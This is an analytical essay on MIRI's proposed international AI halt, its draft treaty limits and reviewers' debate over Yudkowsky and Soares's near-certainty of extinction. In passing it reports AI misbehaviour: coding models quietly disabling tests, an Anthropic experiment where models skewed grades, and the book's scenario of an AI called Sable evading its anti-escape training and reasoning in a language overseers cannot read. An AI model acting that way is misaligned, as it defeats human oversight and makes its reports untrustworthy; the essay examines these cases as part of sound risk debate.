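Four months later, Yudkowsky and Soares asked for more. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, proposes international monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024. People could own a ninth chip if they let inspectors check what they were doing with all nine. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the book's online supplement, puts the price of nine Nvidia H100 chips at $270,000 or more, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that nine chips are dangerous, but they argue against trying to find out exactly how large a datacenter can safely be, because "Erring too high means everyone dies," whereas a limit that is too low only hampers a few interesting projects.

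Yudkowsky had already wanted governments to track every GPU, so the eight-chip limit mostly made that demand more detailed. He and Soares now also wanted a ban on research, which broadened the demand, because his list in TIME had covered chips and training runs but not research. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, so preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely".

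They also turned down the governance team's compromise, which was for countries to take smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. In a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that some countries may prefer this approach. They don't recommend it, because they think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They add that the governance team is working on proposals for such countries anyway.

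### The draft agreements

Two months after the book came out, the governance team published its own version of the book's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with the same limits on training. Both drafts measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and define a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on 16 H100s at full speed.

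| Operations in the training run | Rule in the drafts | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free of oversight | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban | More than 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban | More than 2 years |

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the governance team's agreement, GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The drafts' limit of 10²⁴ would therefore have ruled out GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released when Yudkowsky's article appeared. Yudkowsky had asked for a cap that governments would keep lowering as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁵ in March 2023 would have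 come down to about 6 × 10²³ by the fall of 2025. The drafts' limit is slightly looser than that, so the governance team had put a number on Yudkowsky's demand without making it stricter.

The same estimate is the reason for the restrictions on research. Countries would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, fewer than two chips could do the same work two years later, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring undesirable, even if it is possible. They say they are not excited about restricting research, but see no other way to keep the limits on chips useful.

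Verification would start with intelligence agencies and police finding existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. The book's supplement argues that a large datacenter is hard to hide, since even one inside a mountain, with 10,000 chips running on diesel generators, would need about a tanker truck of fuel every day. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward. In monitored facilities, they could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared computations to see if the results match. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't determine. Under the book's draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Officials would also interview researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the technology.

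In other respects the drafts asked for less than Yudkowsky had in 2023. He had wanted all the large clusters shut down, whereas the drafts would let people keep using existing models such as ChatGPT on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues call their plan "more permissive" for this reason, and admit that a country with working chips could break the agreement and build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The team kept the chips to preserve the benefits of current AI and to make the agreement easier to accept. If Anyone Builds It says in a note that the 16-chip threshold is twice the book's own limit and likely still safe for some time.

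The ban on research also became narrower. In the book's draft, it covers any improvement to the methods behind the leading models that would make them more capable or efficient. By May 2026, MIRI described a ban on methods that would "significantly" increase abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed to get there. This would allow more research, although a strict regulator could still prohibit almost any important work.

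MIRI's plan continued to include force, but with more conditions. The drafts make military action a last resort. Sanctions and visa bans come first except in emergencies, and countries must limit harm to civilians. MIRI's 2026 summary doesn't repeat Yudkowsky's ranking of AI extinction above nuclear war. It describes how the United States and China might reach the agreement in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it had lost the means to build a superintelligence.

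The proposed halt itself hadn't become shorter or easier to end. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under conditions such as researchers building a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts agreeing that the methods work on superintelligence. If MIRI's leaders had come to think alignment was nearly solved, the terms of the halt are one place where that change should have appeared.

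### Air strikes, chip factories and a bill in Congress

In October 2026 Soares told Nicholas Thompson that countries should treat a rogue superintelligence "at least on par with nuclear weapons", and compared this with American strikes on uranium enrichment sites in Iran. According to Gioino, he then said, "I can imagine being in favor of air strikes on Canadian data centers", provided the Canadians were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. This position was, if anything, slightly narrower than Yudkowsky's in the TIME article, though the choice of a friendly neighbor makes it sound more extreme. Yudkowsky had been willing to see an air strike on any country outside the agreement that built a GPU cluster, whereas Soares required a serious attempt at superintelligence.

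Gioino also reports that when Thompson asked how he would spend unlimited money, Soares said he would "buy the chip supply chain" and refuse to supply any more chips. A few companies control the essential steps, which makes the idea more feasible than it sounds. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one of the key machines TSMC uses. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Ending production would go further than the draft agreements, under which factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track them. But Soares was answering a question about unlimited money, so his answer is weak evidence that he wanted more from governments than he had a year before.

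By then, politicians were making similar demands. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a lower threshold than MIRI's. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and this pause might be much shorter than MIRI's halt. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, adds that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the United States would seek international agreements.

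The announcement lists no endorsers. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether MIRI took a position on the bill, so the bill's terms can't be counted as a MIRI demand. MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban. In 2024 it wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely.

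### Tactics and odds

One could read the off switch as a sign that MIRI's position had softened. An organization that asks only for the ability to stop seems to accept that people might sensibly decide to carry on, and that there is time to wait for their decision. If MIRI were nearly certain of extinction and expected superintelligence within a few years, it should have found that wait alarming.

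The off switch may instead have been a tactic. To halt AI development, governments first need to know where the chips are and have the legal power to shut them down, so anyone who wants a halt also wants an off switch. A government that isn't afraid of extinction might still want one to deal with terrorists or unstable rivals. The governance team made this argument openly, and attributed its more modest request to a lack of political will, not to new doubts about the danger. This reading fits the record better, especially since Yudkowsky and Soares advised in 2025 against stopping at the off switch. But someone whose confidence had fallen could use the same tactic, so the off switch doesn't prove that MIRI's *c* had stayed the same.

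The demand for a halt is also less informative than it looks. The critic in the *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thread who put Yudkowsky's probability of doom above 99 percent thought that risking nuclear war made sense at that figure, but was "absolutely insane" below 20 percent. Whether that is right depends on two other numbers. Let *q* be the probability of extinction if governments carry on as before, *r* the fraction of this risk that a halt would remove, and *w* the probability that enforcing the halt causes a war that is just as bad. On these assumptions, a halt does more good than harm if

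r·q > w

If a halt would remove half the risk and add a 5 percent chance of such a war, it is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 10 percent, so someone who puts *q* at 20 percent should support it just as someone at 99 percent should. The critic can reject it at 20 percent only by assuming that the war is more likely or the halt less effective. Another participant mentioned that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But, as somebody replied, neither target belonged to a nuclear power, and a strike on China would be far more dangerous.

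MIRI's governance team argues that a halt would be justified even if extinction were unlikely. Scher and colleagues write, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and point out that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. A ban also appeals to people who aren't sure how superintelligence would turn out. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the Sanders bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune. So Yudkowsky and Soares could have become much less certain of extinction and still wanted a halt.

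However, the 10 percent argument shows only that the danger would justify drastic action, not that a halt is better than a less drastic measure such as licensing AI companies. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because no regulator knows how to align advanced AI either, and they doubt that early AIs could safely solve the problem for us. Their preference for a halt thus depends on alignment being hard, which is a claim about *m*, the probability that a superintelligence built under present conditions is misaligned. Bensinger had made the same connection in 2024. The demand for a halt is therefore decent evidence that MIRI still thought *m* was high, but we can't tell from it whether MIRI's estimate was 80 percent or 99.

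### Soares's retirement savings

Soares told Thompson that he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for about a decade. His not saving at all may be stronger evidence of his beliefs than a policy proposal, since he bears the cost himself if he is wrong. The 401(k) detail is weaker evidence because the account dates from his job at Google, which he left in 2014 to join MIRI. Employees normally pay into a 401(k) through their employer's payroll, so his contributions would have ended then whatever he believed about AI.

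Even a decision not to save for retirement doesn't require near-certainty of extinction. If a person expects savings to triple in value by retirement but sees only a 30 percent chance of living to spend them, each dollar saved returns 90 cents on average, and spending it now is better. Someone who expected AI to make everybody rich might not save either. Soares's reason is that he expects AI to kill people first, and his forecast of "more than 50%" within ten years would be enough to make saving seem a bad choice.

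If he stopped saving about ten years ago, that was around 2016, well before ChatGPT and the TIME article. His choice shows that he had long been planning for a short future, but not that he became more certain after 2023. He also hadn't changed his mind enough to start saving again.

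## Reviewers on whether the argument had changed

Soares had been planning for a short future since well before ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for even longer. Reviewers who knew their earlier work wanted to know how the last decade of AI had changed their argument. In September 2025, Clara Collier wrote in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that it had not changed the argument at all, and she called their book "a regression".

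Collier worries about superintelligence herself. She disagrees with MIRI's old arguments but thinks they make sense on their own terms, and she finds the book less coherent. She argues that MIRI worked out its core story between 2005 and 2008, and that Yudkowsky and Soares have reached the same conclusion even though companies now build AI in a completely different way from the one Yudkowsky had in mind then. She says they mention facts about current models that support the conclusion and leave out facts that don't. She also says the conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, which they hardly discuss.

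Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied the same month in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, using a summary of the book's premises from Peter Wildeford's review. Collier answered in the comments, where both conceded some points.

### The story from 2008

As Collier tells the old story, an AI becomes better than humans at AI research and improves itself faster and faster until it exceeds all of humanity combined. The values people tried to give it come out warped beyond recognition, and it has no reason to keep us alive. People who argued about this online called the rapid self-improvement "foom", and its speed was once a large part of Yudkowsky's public case. He debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and the collected edition includes a technical report he wrote on the subject in 2013.

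He was then imagining hand-coded programs. Like most AI researchers at the time, he saw little potential in deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and he has since admitted this was a mistake. Collier finds it odd that such a large mistake about how people would build AI did not change what he expects AI to do.

Collier's best example is the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted", where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will have strange aims because nobody can write its aims in by hand. But she says Yudkowsky already expected strange aims in 2006, when he assumed that engineers would write AIs by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. If he still believes this, she says, it doesn't matter how people built the weaker systems that came before.

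Harms doesn't remember this ever being the argument. Harms says the difficulty was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would arrive at them. If that is what Yudkowsky thought, he had little reason to change his mind when deep learning took over, because nobody knows how to train the right values into an AI either.

One part of the argument did change. Yudkowsky used to stress that human values are fragile, so that an AI with most of them could still ruin the future because it lacked one or two. Harms quotes him as saying that the book puts little emphasis on this because current methods are too crude to get an AI that close to human values. He now expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but lead to very different results outside it. His reason for expecting misalignment has changed, but *m*, the probability of misalignment, has stayed close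 to one.

Collier also complains that the objections and replies in the chapter on whether an AI would keep people alive all date from 2008 or earlier. She declines to say whether the replies are good, though she finds some more convincing than others. An old reply can still be correct, and most of the book's intended readers had never heard these. Vaniver (2025), who shared *More Was Possible* on LessWrong, was torn over whether it was sensible for Collier to demand an explanation of why the old view was still relevant.

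### Facts about current models

Yudkowsky and Soares use Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot persona that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage, to show how strange AIs can turn out. Collier objects that a jealous rage is hardly alien. She adds that the book leaves out how extremely rare such open hostility had become, even with 700 million people using ChatGPT every week. She thinks language models may pick up human values and ways of thinking because developers train them on human writing, so the fact that AIs are grown could count against MIRI's argument. She also sees an ordinary reason why chatbots flatter people, even into dependence or psychosis, since flattery keeps customers coming back.

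Harms doubted that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, if it had any. Companies had reduced one kind of misbehavior, but chatbots still encouraged delusions, and coding models quietly disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Harms then denied that anyone had solved alignment for current models and offered to bet on it. Commenters pointed out that Collier had claimed only that behavior like Sydney's was now rare, and Harms conceded the point.

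Another MIRI employee, speaking personally, questioned Collier's explanation of the flattery. A common theory among alignment researchers is that chatbots flatter because people rate flattering answers highly. If so, more training to please raters should make a model flatter more. In a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, optimizing answers against a model of human preferences increased only one of three kinds of flattery, while reinforcement learning increased two. The models already flattered people a good deal before the reinforcement learning began. Given these mixed results, Collier was too confident that the motive was ordinary, but the results don't show that it was alien either.

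She also wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that studying current systems can teach us anything. The book doesn't support this, since they discuss such systems at length and describe researchers who try to read AIs' inner workings as heroes. Harms says they see present research as relevant but insufficient.

Her charge of selectivity is harder to dismiss. Harms explains that the book discusses language models because readers know them and because they show how little anyone understands about what goes on inside them. That doesn't fully answer the charge, because the book also treats o1's behavior in the hacking exercise as evidence that training for success produces wanting. If bad behavior in current models supports the thesis, good behavior should count against it at least a little, unless we would expect good behavior whether or not the thesis is true. Soares gave Spencer Greenberg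 a reason to expect this with his two theories about early humans, but a reader of the Sydney example would also need to know what happened afterward.

### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Part of this dispute came from Collier's wording. In the version of the review that Harms quotes, she says that everything else in the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but the published text refers to a fast takeoff instead. An intelligence explosion happens when AIs build better AIs, whereas a takeoff can be fast for other reasons. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an earlier LessWrong post, distinguishes progress that breaks sharply with the previous trend from progress that is merely very fast. In the comments on her review, Collier agreed that her most extreme wording was "not accurate", and said the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier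 systems.

Collier reports that Yudkowsky, after seeing an earlier version of her essay, said he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She replies that without some radical break, it's very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Harms examines which of the book's premises depend on rapid AI progress. Harms argues that a superintelligence could be possible, have an alien mind and want power whether people took three years to build it or thirty. Harms concedes that people might learn to align AIs if progress were slow, and guesses that Collier's real objection is to the premise that humanity gets only one attempt. Harms also notes that Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, barely improves itself before humanity has lost control.

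The book also does not assume that there will be only one superintelligence, contrary to what Collier had suggested. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Harms on these points and wrote that replying to Collier felt like "arguing with a phantom".

However, this defense doesn't answer Collier's point that no earlier model in the story could improve itself as Sable does. The engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to change itself to reason better and how to get around its training against escaping. A defender in the comments replied that earlier models had thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable was simply the first one clever enough to carry out a successful plan. Even when progress is gradual, some model has to be the first to succeed.

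The defender also compared Sable's advantages with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to use tools and to reason at length before answering, partly on data written by other AIs. Each of these was a large step, but the defender admitted that real progress would probably be somewhat smoother than in the book. Collier admitted that human engineers, not Sable, had first given the model a private language to reason in. But she pointed out that its thoughts later drift into another language that its makers can't read, and another commenter agreed that this amounts to a sudden jump that breaks their oversight.

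Harms is right that Sable doesn't undergo an intelligence explosion before it wins. Collier is right that the book gives the idea only two sentences in its introduction, and that the story includes an abrupt gain in ability. But the jump in the story doesn't show that the book's argument needs one. That depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems before they face a system that could kill everyone.

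### What people learn before the attempt that counts

Collier thinks gradual progress would give us more than one attempt. Harms replies by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. We already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help, but if the asteroid arrives soon, we still get only one try. Harms sees failures with weaker AIs as similarly useful practice at an easier task, and agrees that a long, slow period of practice would help.

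Yudkowsky and Soares say in their online supplement that the AIs people can safely test are in "a different regime" from an AI that could kill everyone, much as a space probe on the ground is in a different situation from one in flight. In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds no clear explanation of why the division between the two kinds of AI should be so sharp. Kraus guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares expect intelligence to rise steeply once it passes some threshold, as when human ancestors surpassed chimpanzees, and says that such a rise is far from certain.

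A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who stated the disagreement more precisely. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures, and says Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as the same.

They are easy to separate with a little algebra. Suppose there are *n* generations of AI between now and the first one that could defeat us. Let *f*₀ be the probability that the critical attempt fails if people learn nothing along the way, and let *t* be the fraction of the remaining risk that they remove by studying each generation. The probability of failure is then

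f = f₀(1 − t)ⁿ

There is only one critical attempt here, however large *n* is. If *f*₀ is 98 percent and people learn nothing that carries over, *f* stays at 98 percent. If each of ten generations removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, *f* falls to about 80 percent, and if each removes 20 percent, *f* falls to about 11 percent. To keep *f* at 95 percent or more over ten generations, *t*, the share of the remaining risk that each generation removes, can't exceed about 0.3 percent. With only one generation, *t* could be about ten times as large.

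Harms is right that slow progress doesn't give us a second critical attempt, but it does make near-certainty harder to defend, as Collier argues, because even a small amount of learning adds up. A fast takeoff would keep *n* small. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares can defend near-certainty only if *t* is almost zero.

Yudkowsky had given reasons for expecting this in *AGI Ruin*, where he argued that some of the worst problems appear only at the critical attempt and that modest results hardly help. On his view, the formula wrongly assumes that each generation removes a steady share of the risk. Harms is less sure. He calls it a hard call whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be very similar to current models, and has heard people argue both ways. Someone who gave even odds to learning nothing and to removing 20 percent of the risk per generation would put failure at about 54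 percent over ten generations. That is still terrifying, but it isn't near-certainty. Harms agreed in the comments that the book doesn't prove that everyone will certainly die.

The philosopher Will MacAskill pressed the same point in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked how anyone can be so confident that present work, if it is insufficient rather than irrelevant, will stay insufficient even with help from AIs nearly as capable as people. In his own review, he had complained that the book skips from current models to strong superintelligence and leaves out the period when each generation could help align the next. Buck Shlegeris writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how many opportunities to reduce the risk will come up along the way.

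Another commenter rejected the idea of a critical attempt. If genetic engineering made each generation of humans a little more capable, the commenter argued, the improved humans would gradually take over more companies, offices and wealth, without anyone building "the superhuman" who seizes the world. The commenter expected AIs to gain control in the same way, with people able to correct mistakes as they go.

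One reply to the objection was that humanity could pass the point of no return long before anyone noticed. The person who made it observed that much of the stock market's value had come to depend on AI within five years, which already made AI harder to stop. So the objection rules out a single dramatic test but doesn't show that people would use their chances to correct course.

Another argument for a sudden takeoff doesn't require self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a different kind of AI will replace language models, and that it will take at most about thirty person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. People would then have almost no time to study the kind of AI that mattered. But this argument may not support the book's thesis, which is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". A system built with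 very different techniques from language models might not meet that condition, even if it was very dangerous.

### Other readers of the same old case

Kraus begins with Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity" and writes that his pessimism "has remained stable" although much has changed in AI since then. As evidence, Kraus notes that the New York Times had recently called Yudkowsky AI's prophet of doom. This describes Yudkowsky's public stance fairly, but it compares an overall forecast from 2022 with a book that mainly defends a conditional claim, so it can't show that both the forecast and the conditional claim stayed the same. Kraus objects that the thesis was still unproven in 2025, but doesn't treat the stability as a fault.

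Scott Aaronson counts the argument's age in its favor. He calls the book the culmination of 25 years of work and thinks events now support its argument. He says Yudkowsky foresaw that AIs would misbehave and that companies would race one another and drop their safety promises. Aaronson regretted having needed so much evidence and wrote that the least he could do now was update his views.

Aaronson also accused skeptics of repeating their talking points whatever happens, the failing that Collier finds in Yudkowsky. When a commenter wished that people would worry about today's AI and forget about science fiction, Aaronson imagined somebody in 2015 saying the same about AIs that pass the Turing test and solve Olympiad problems. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the predictions that came true, but nobody has tested his separate prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Aaronson remained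 much less confident about that prediction than the book, and he still wasn't sure that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in a way that will matter in practice.

Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of the case and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, she notes that he has been making the same point for almost two decades, but doesn't hold that against him. She objects that the book relies on two premises it barely defends: that nobody can soon build an AI that answers questions superhumanly well without also giving it long-term goals of its own, and that there is no sense in waiting for more warning signs. Like Collier, she thinks the weakest part is the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. The book left her as unsure as before whether people could shape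 an AI's goals well enough to survive.

Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book "certainly better than Yudkowsky's blog posts", whereas Collier tells newcomers to read the old posts for the real argument. Both reviewers wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to say more about the new evidence. Collier thinks that some of it counts against them, while the Transformer review says they missed an opportunity by making too little use of the growing evidence that their fears are starting to come true.

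Scott Alexander, a prominent blogger on AI, recommended the book, and Zvi, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, calls his review very positive. But in a passage quoted in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Alexander says that Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to imagine a single AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about this before and still didn't understand why they thought so. He evidently saw no change in their argument about takeoff, and he counted that against their case. Since a friendly reader who knew Yudkowsky and Soares had the same impression as Collier, her reading can't be explained by hostility.

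Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have taken the new facts into account and changed their minds about some things, but that none of these facts alters the main conclusion. He still considers both men overconfident. He also thinks Collier has failed to update her understanding of what they argue.

Some of the book's defenders filled its gaps with arguments from the online supplement or from Yudkowsky's older writing. Collier refused to give the book credit for these, with some justification, because Yudkowsky and Soares meant the book to stand on its own. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who had been looking for a standard statement of the case to respond to, also judged that the book came closest.

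### Failure to learn, or nothing to unlearn

An unchanged conclusion can mean that somebody ignored the evidence or that the conclusion never depended on what changed. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking doesn't need to reconsider that advice when the patient switches brands.

If Yudkowsky's argument never depended on how people build AI, facts about how they build it can't have given him much more support. He was already close to certain when he expected hand-coded AIs, and someone who starts at 98 percent can gain at most two percentage points from learning that AIs are grown. That fact may still help new readers see the problem, as Harms says.

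Robin Hanson, an old opponent of Yudkowsky's, thinks the argument is too general. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Hanson reads the book as claiming that how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want later, and objects that this "proves way too much". Mowshowitz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares never said prediction was impossible. But the more they concede that training can tell us about an AI's later aims, the more their conclusion should depend on the details of that training.

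Yudkowsky's old predictions are a better test, because some of them failed. He once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. In a response to Collier that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish calls this understandable at the time but "quite wrong", and says the slower progress means people might be able to use AIs that aren't yet strongly superhuman to help with alignment. Mowshowitz agrees that the extra time is a major source of hope, though he expects it to last years rather than decades.

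In the formula, *n* turned out larger than Yudkowsky had expected. Unless he was certain that *t* was zero, this should have lowered his estimate at least slightly. Neither the book nor his replies to reviewers, as the reviewers report them, mention such a change. This is the best evidence that he failed to learn something, but it doesn't show how far his estimate should have fallen, since that depends on *t*.

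At least one person who takes Yudkowsky's arguments seriously did change their mind. Yudkowsky objects to proposals for aligning an AI that nobody can write down formally. The AI researcher known as Janus, as quoted by Zvi, told him that this pessimism was reasonable at first, but that the evidence of the past few years had made such methods look much more promising. Janus couldn't fully explain why they worked, and called it "grace". An impression that Janus can't yet explain isn't strong evidence, but it does suggest that the behavior of language models is relevant to the old argument.

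The same is true of a result that moved a critic in the other direction. The review in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting it, the reviewer added that a new report from Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, the models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when a good grade would lead to punishment. The models seem to have cared about something other than accurate grading, which supports the book's premise about wanting. But they seem to have wanted to spare the author, which isn't a very alien goal.

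Researchers could test whether lessons carry over by choosing an alignment method in advance, predicting how often it would fail on a much more capable model, and then comparing the prediction with the result. If such predictions stayed accurate through several large gains in ability, *t* would probably be well above zero. If methods that had looked reliable kept failing whenever models improved, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much better case that *t* is close to zero.

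Yudkowsky and Soares can say that any success in such tests belongs to the safe regime and is weak evidence about the dangerous one. They may be right, but then no result obtained before superintelligence could lower their *c*, and we couldn't tell from their steadiness whether they had weighed the evidence. Soares's answers to Greenberg allow for one exception, a reliable way of reading an AI's mind, though he didn't say how reliable it would have to be.

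## Reviewers on whether the certainty was justified

Some people who recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book thought its thesis was wrong. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and once worked with both authors, says in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he knows of nothing else for lay readers that makes the basic case for misalignment risk half as well. He would happily recommend the book, with the warning that he doesn't accept its conclusion. He thinks it's unclear whether humanity will survive and would have supported a book that said so. He and several other reviewers objected to the near-certainty, for different reasons.

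### The title and the text

Shlegeris's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares often state or imply their thesis without its condition, as their title does. The full thesis covers only superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding, and he is "quite sympathetic" to a claim of that kind. He considers two arguments that could lead from the limited claim to the one in the title, and doubts both.

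One argument assumes that the world will look much as it does now when somebody builds superintelligence, either because that happens very soon or because weaker AIs change little before then. Shlegeris used to make this argument, and when he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he understood them to be making it too. He began to change his mind about how suddenly AI would take off about five years before their book came out. He no longer thinks this is their argument, because they don't claim to know when superintelligence will come and don't want to argue that weaker AIs will be unimportant.

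The other argument allows that the world may have changed a great deal by the time superintelligence is built, which might be decades away. By then people might have used powerful AIs for years, and researchers might have seen many AIs do harmful things that nobody intended. To defend the book's title in that case, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that none of these changes would improve our chances of survival. Shlegeris believes they are confident of this premise, but he thinks it is false and that they write almost nothing about it in the book.

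Let *u* be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence does so under present conditions, and *v* the probability that everyone dies if they do it under different ones. The probability that the title is true is then

u·c + (1 − u)·v

where *c* is still the probability of extinction under present conditions. Suppose *c* is 98 percent. A reader who puts both *u* and *v* at 30 percent accepts the thesis almost completely and still gives the title only even odds. Raising *u* to 95 percent, as in the argument Shlegeris used to make, brings the title to about 95 percent. So does leaving *u* at 30 percent and raising *v* to 95 percent, as in the argument he now attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares. The title can therefore be right, but it needs one of these two premises as well as the thesis.

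One commenter pointed to the word *anyone* in the title and replied that a researcher with a promising alignment method must also expect every company to use it, because a single company that kept using today's methods would be enough to kill us. If four companies each had a 90 percent chance of adopting the method, all four would adopt it only about 66 percent of the time. This is a good reason to worry about the least careful company, but it assumes that this company would succeed before governments or more careful companies with powerful AIs could stop it.

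Other readers suspected that the book's title was exaggerated for effect. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post, replies that Yudkowsky and Soares have for years consistently written like people who literally believe it. The post also finds no obvious mistake in their reasoning, though it is somewhat sympathetic to the complaint that public campaigns favor sensational claims. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that he disagreed with both the title and the thesis.

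The critics also write with their audiences in mind. One critic, commenting on *The title is reasonable*, explains that among people who simply find AI cool, they argue that it is an insanely dangerous technology. They mention the chance of survival mainly to avoid being taken for a "99.999% doomer". On LessWrong, the same critic takes the danger for granted and writes mostly about what they dispute. Someone who reads only those posts could easily overestimate how far apart the two sides are.

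### Adelstein's five ways to survive

In his review, the blogger Matthew Adelstein lists five things that could save humanity and estimates the probability of each, assuming the ones before it have failed.

| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be good enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
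| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Adelstein multiplies the five chances of failure, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, to get his figure of 2.6 percent. He adds that giving each safeguard a 90 percent chance of failing would raise the total to only 59 percent, and giving each an 80 percent chance would make it about one in three. An overall forecast of 95 percent would require about a 99 percent chance of failure at every stage. Adelstein calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still thinks a misaligned superintelligence is much more likely to kill the average reader than a car crash is.

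The 2.6 percent is an overall forecast, and it includes futures in which AI takes control but leaves people alive. The row about ordinary training is the one to compare with the book's thesis. Adelstein gives a 30 percent probability that ordinary training fails, meaning that a superintelligence built with roughly current methods would kill or disempower everyone. Comparing his 2.6 percent with the 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky gave Roose exaggerates their disagreement about *c*. Their gap on *c* is still very large, at about 70 points.

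Long before the book, Yudkowsky had a name for calculations like Adelstein's, the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough stages and giving none of them an extreme probability. His example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump about a 50 percent chance at each. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an earlier estimate than Adelstein's, also worked in stages and came to about 5 percent. A commenter on the report guessed that this fallacy was a main reason some people's estimates were so much lower than others'.

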